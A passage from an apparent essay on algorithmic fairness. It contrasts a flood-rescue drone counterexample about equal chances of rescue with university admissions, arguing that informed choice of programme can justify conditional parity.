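The other counterexample is about rescue drones after a flood. One group mostly lives in the city and another mostly in the suburbs, because people slightly prefer to live near members of their own group. A drone saves more people in the densely populated city, so a system that maximises the number of lives saved sends most drones there, which leaves the suburban group much less likely to survive. Hertweck and colleagues argue that the groups should have equal chances of rescue even though no injustice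 led them to live in different places. They accept that one may have to compromise between equal chances and saving as many people as possible.

The drone system could satisfy conditional parity given location, just as the invented university satisfies it given programme. But everyone in the flood needs the same thing, and nobody gave up a claim to it by moving to the suburbs. Applicants to medicine and computer science want different things, and they can find out before applying which programme is harder to get into. If they had good information and a real opportunity to choose either programme, it is reasonable for their choice to affect their chances of admission.
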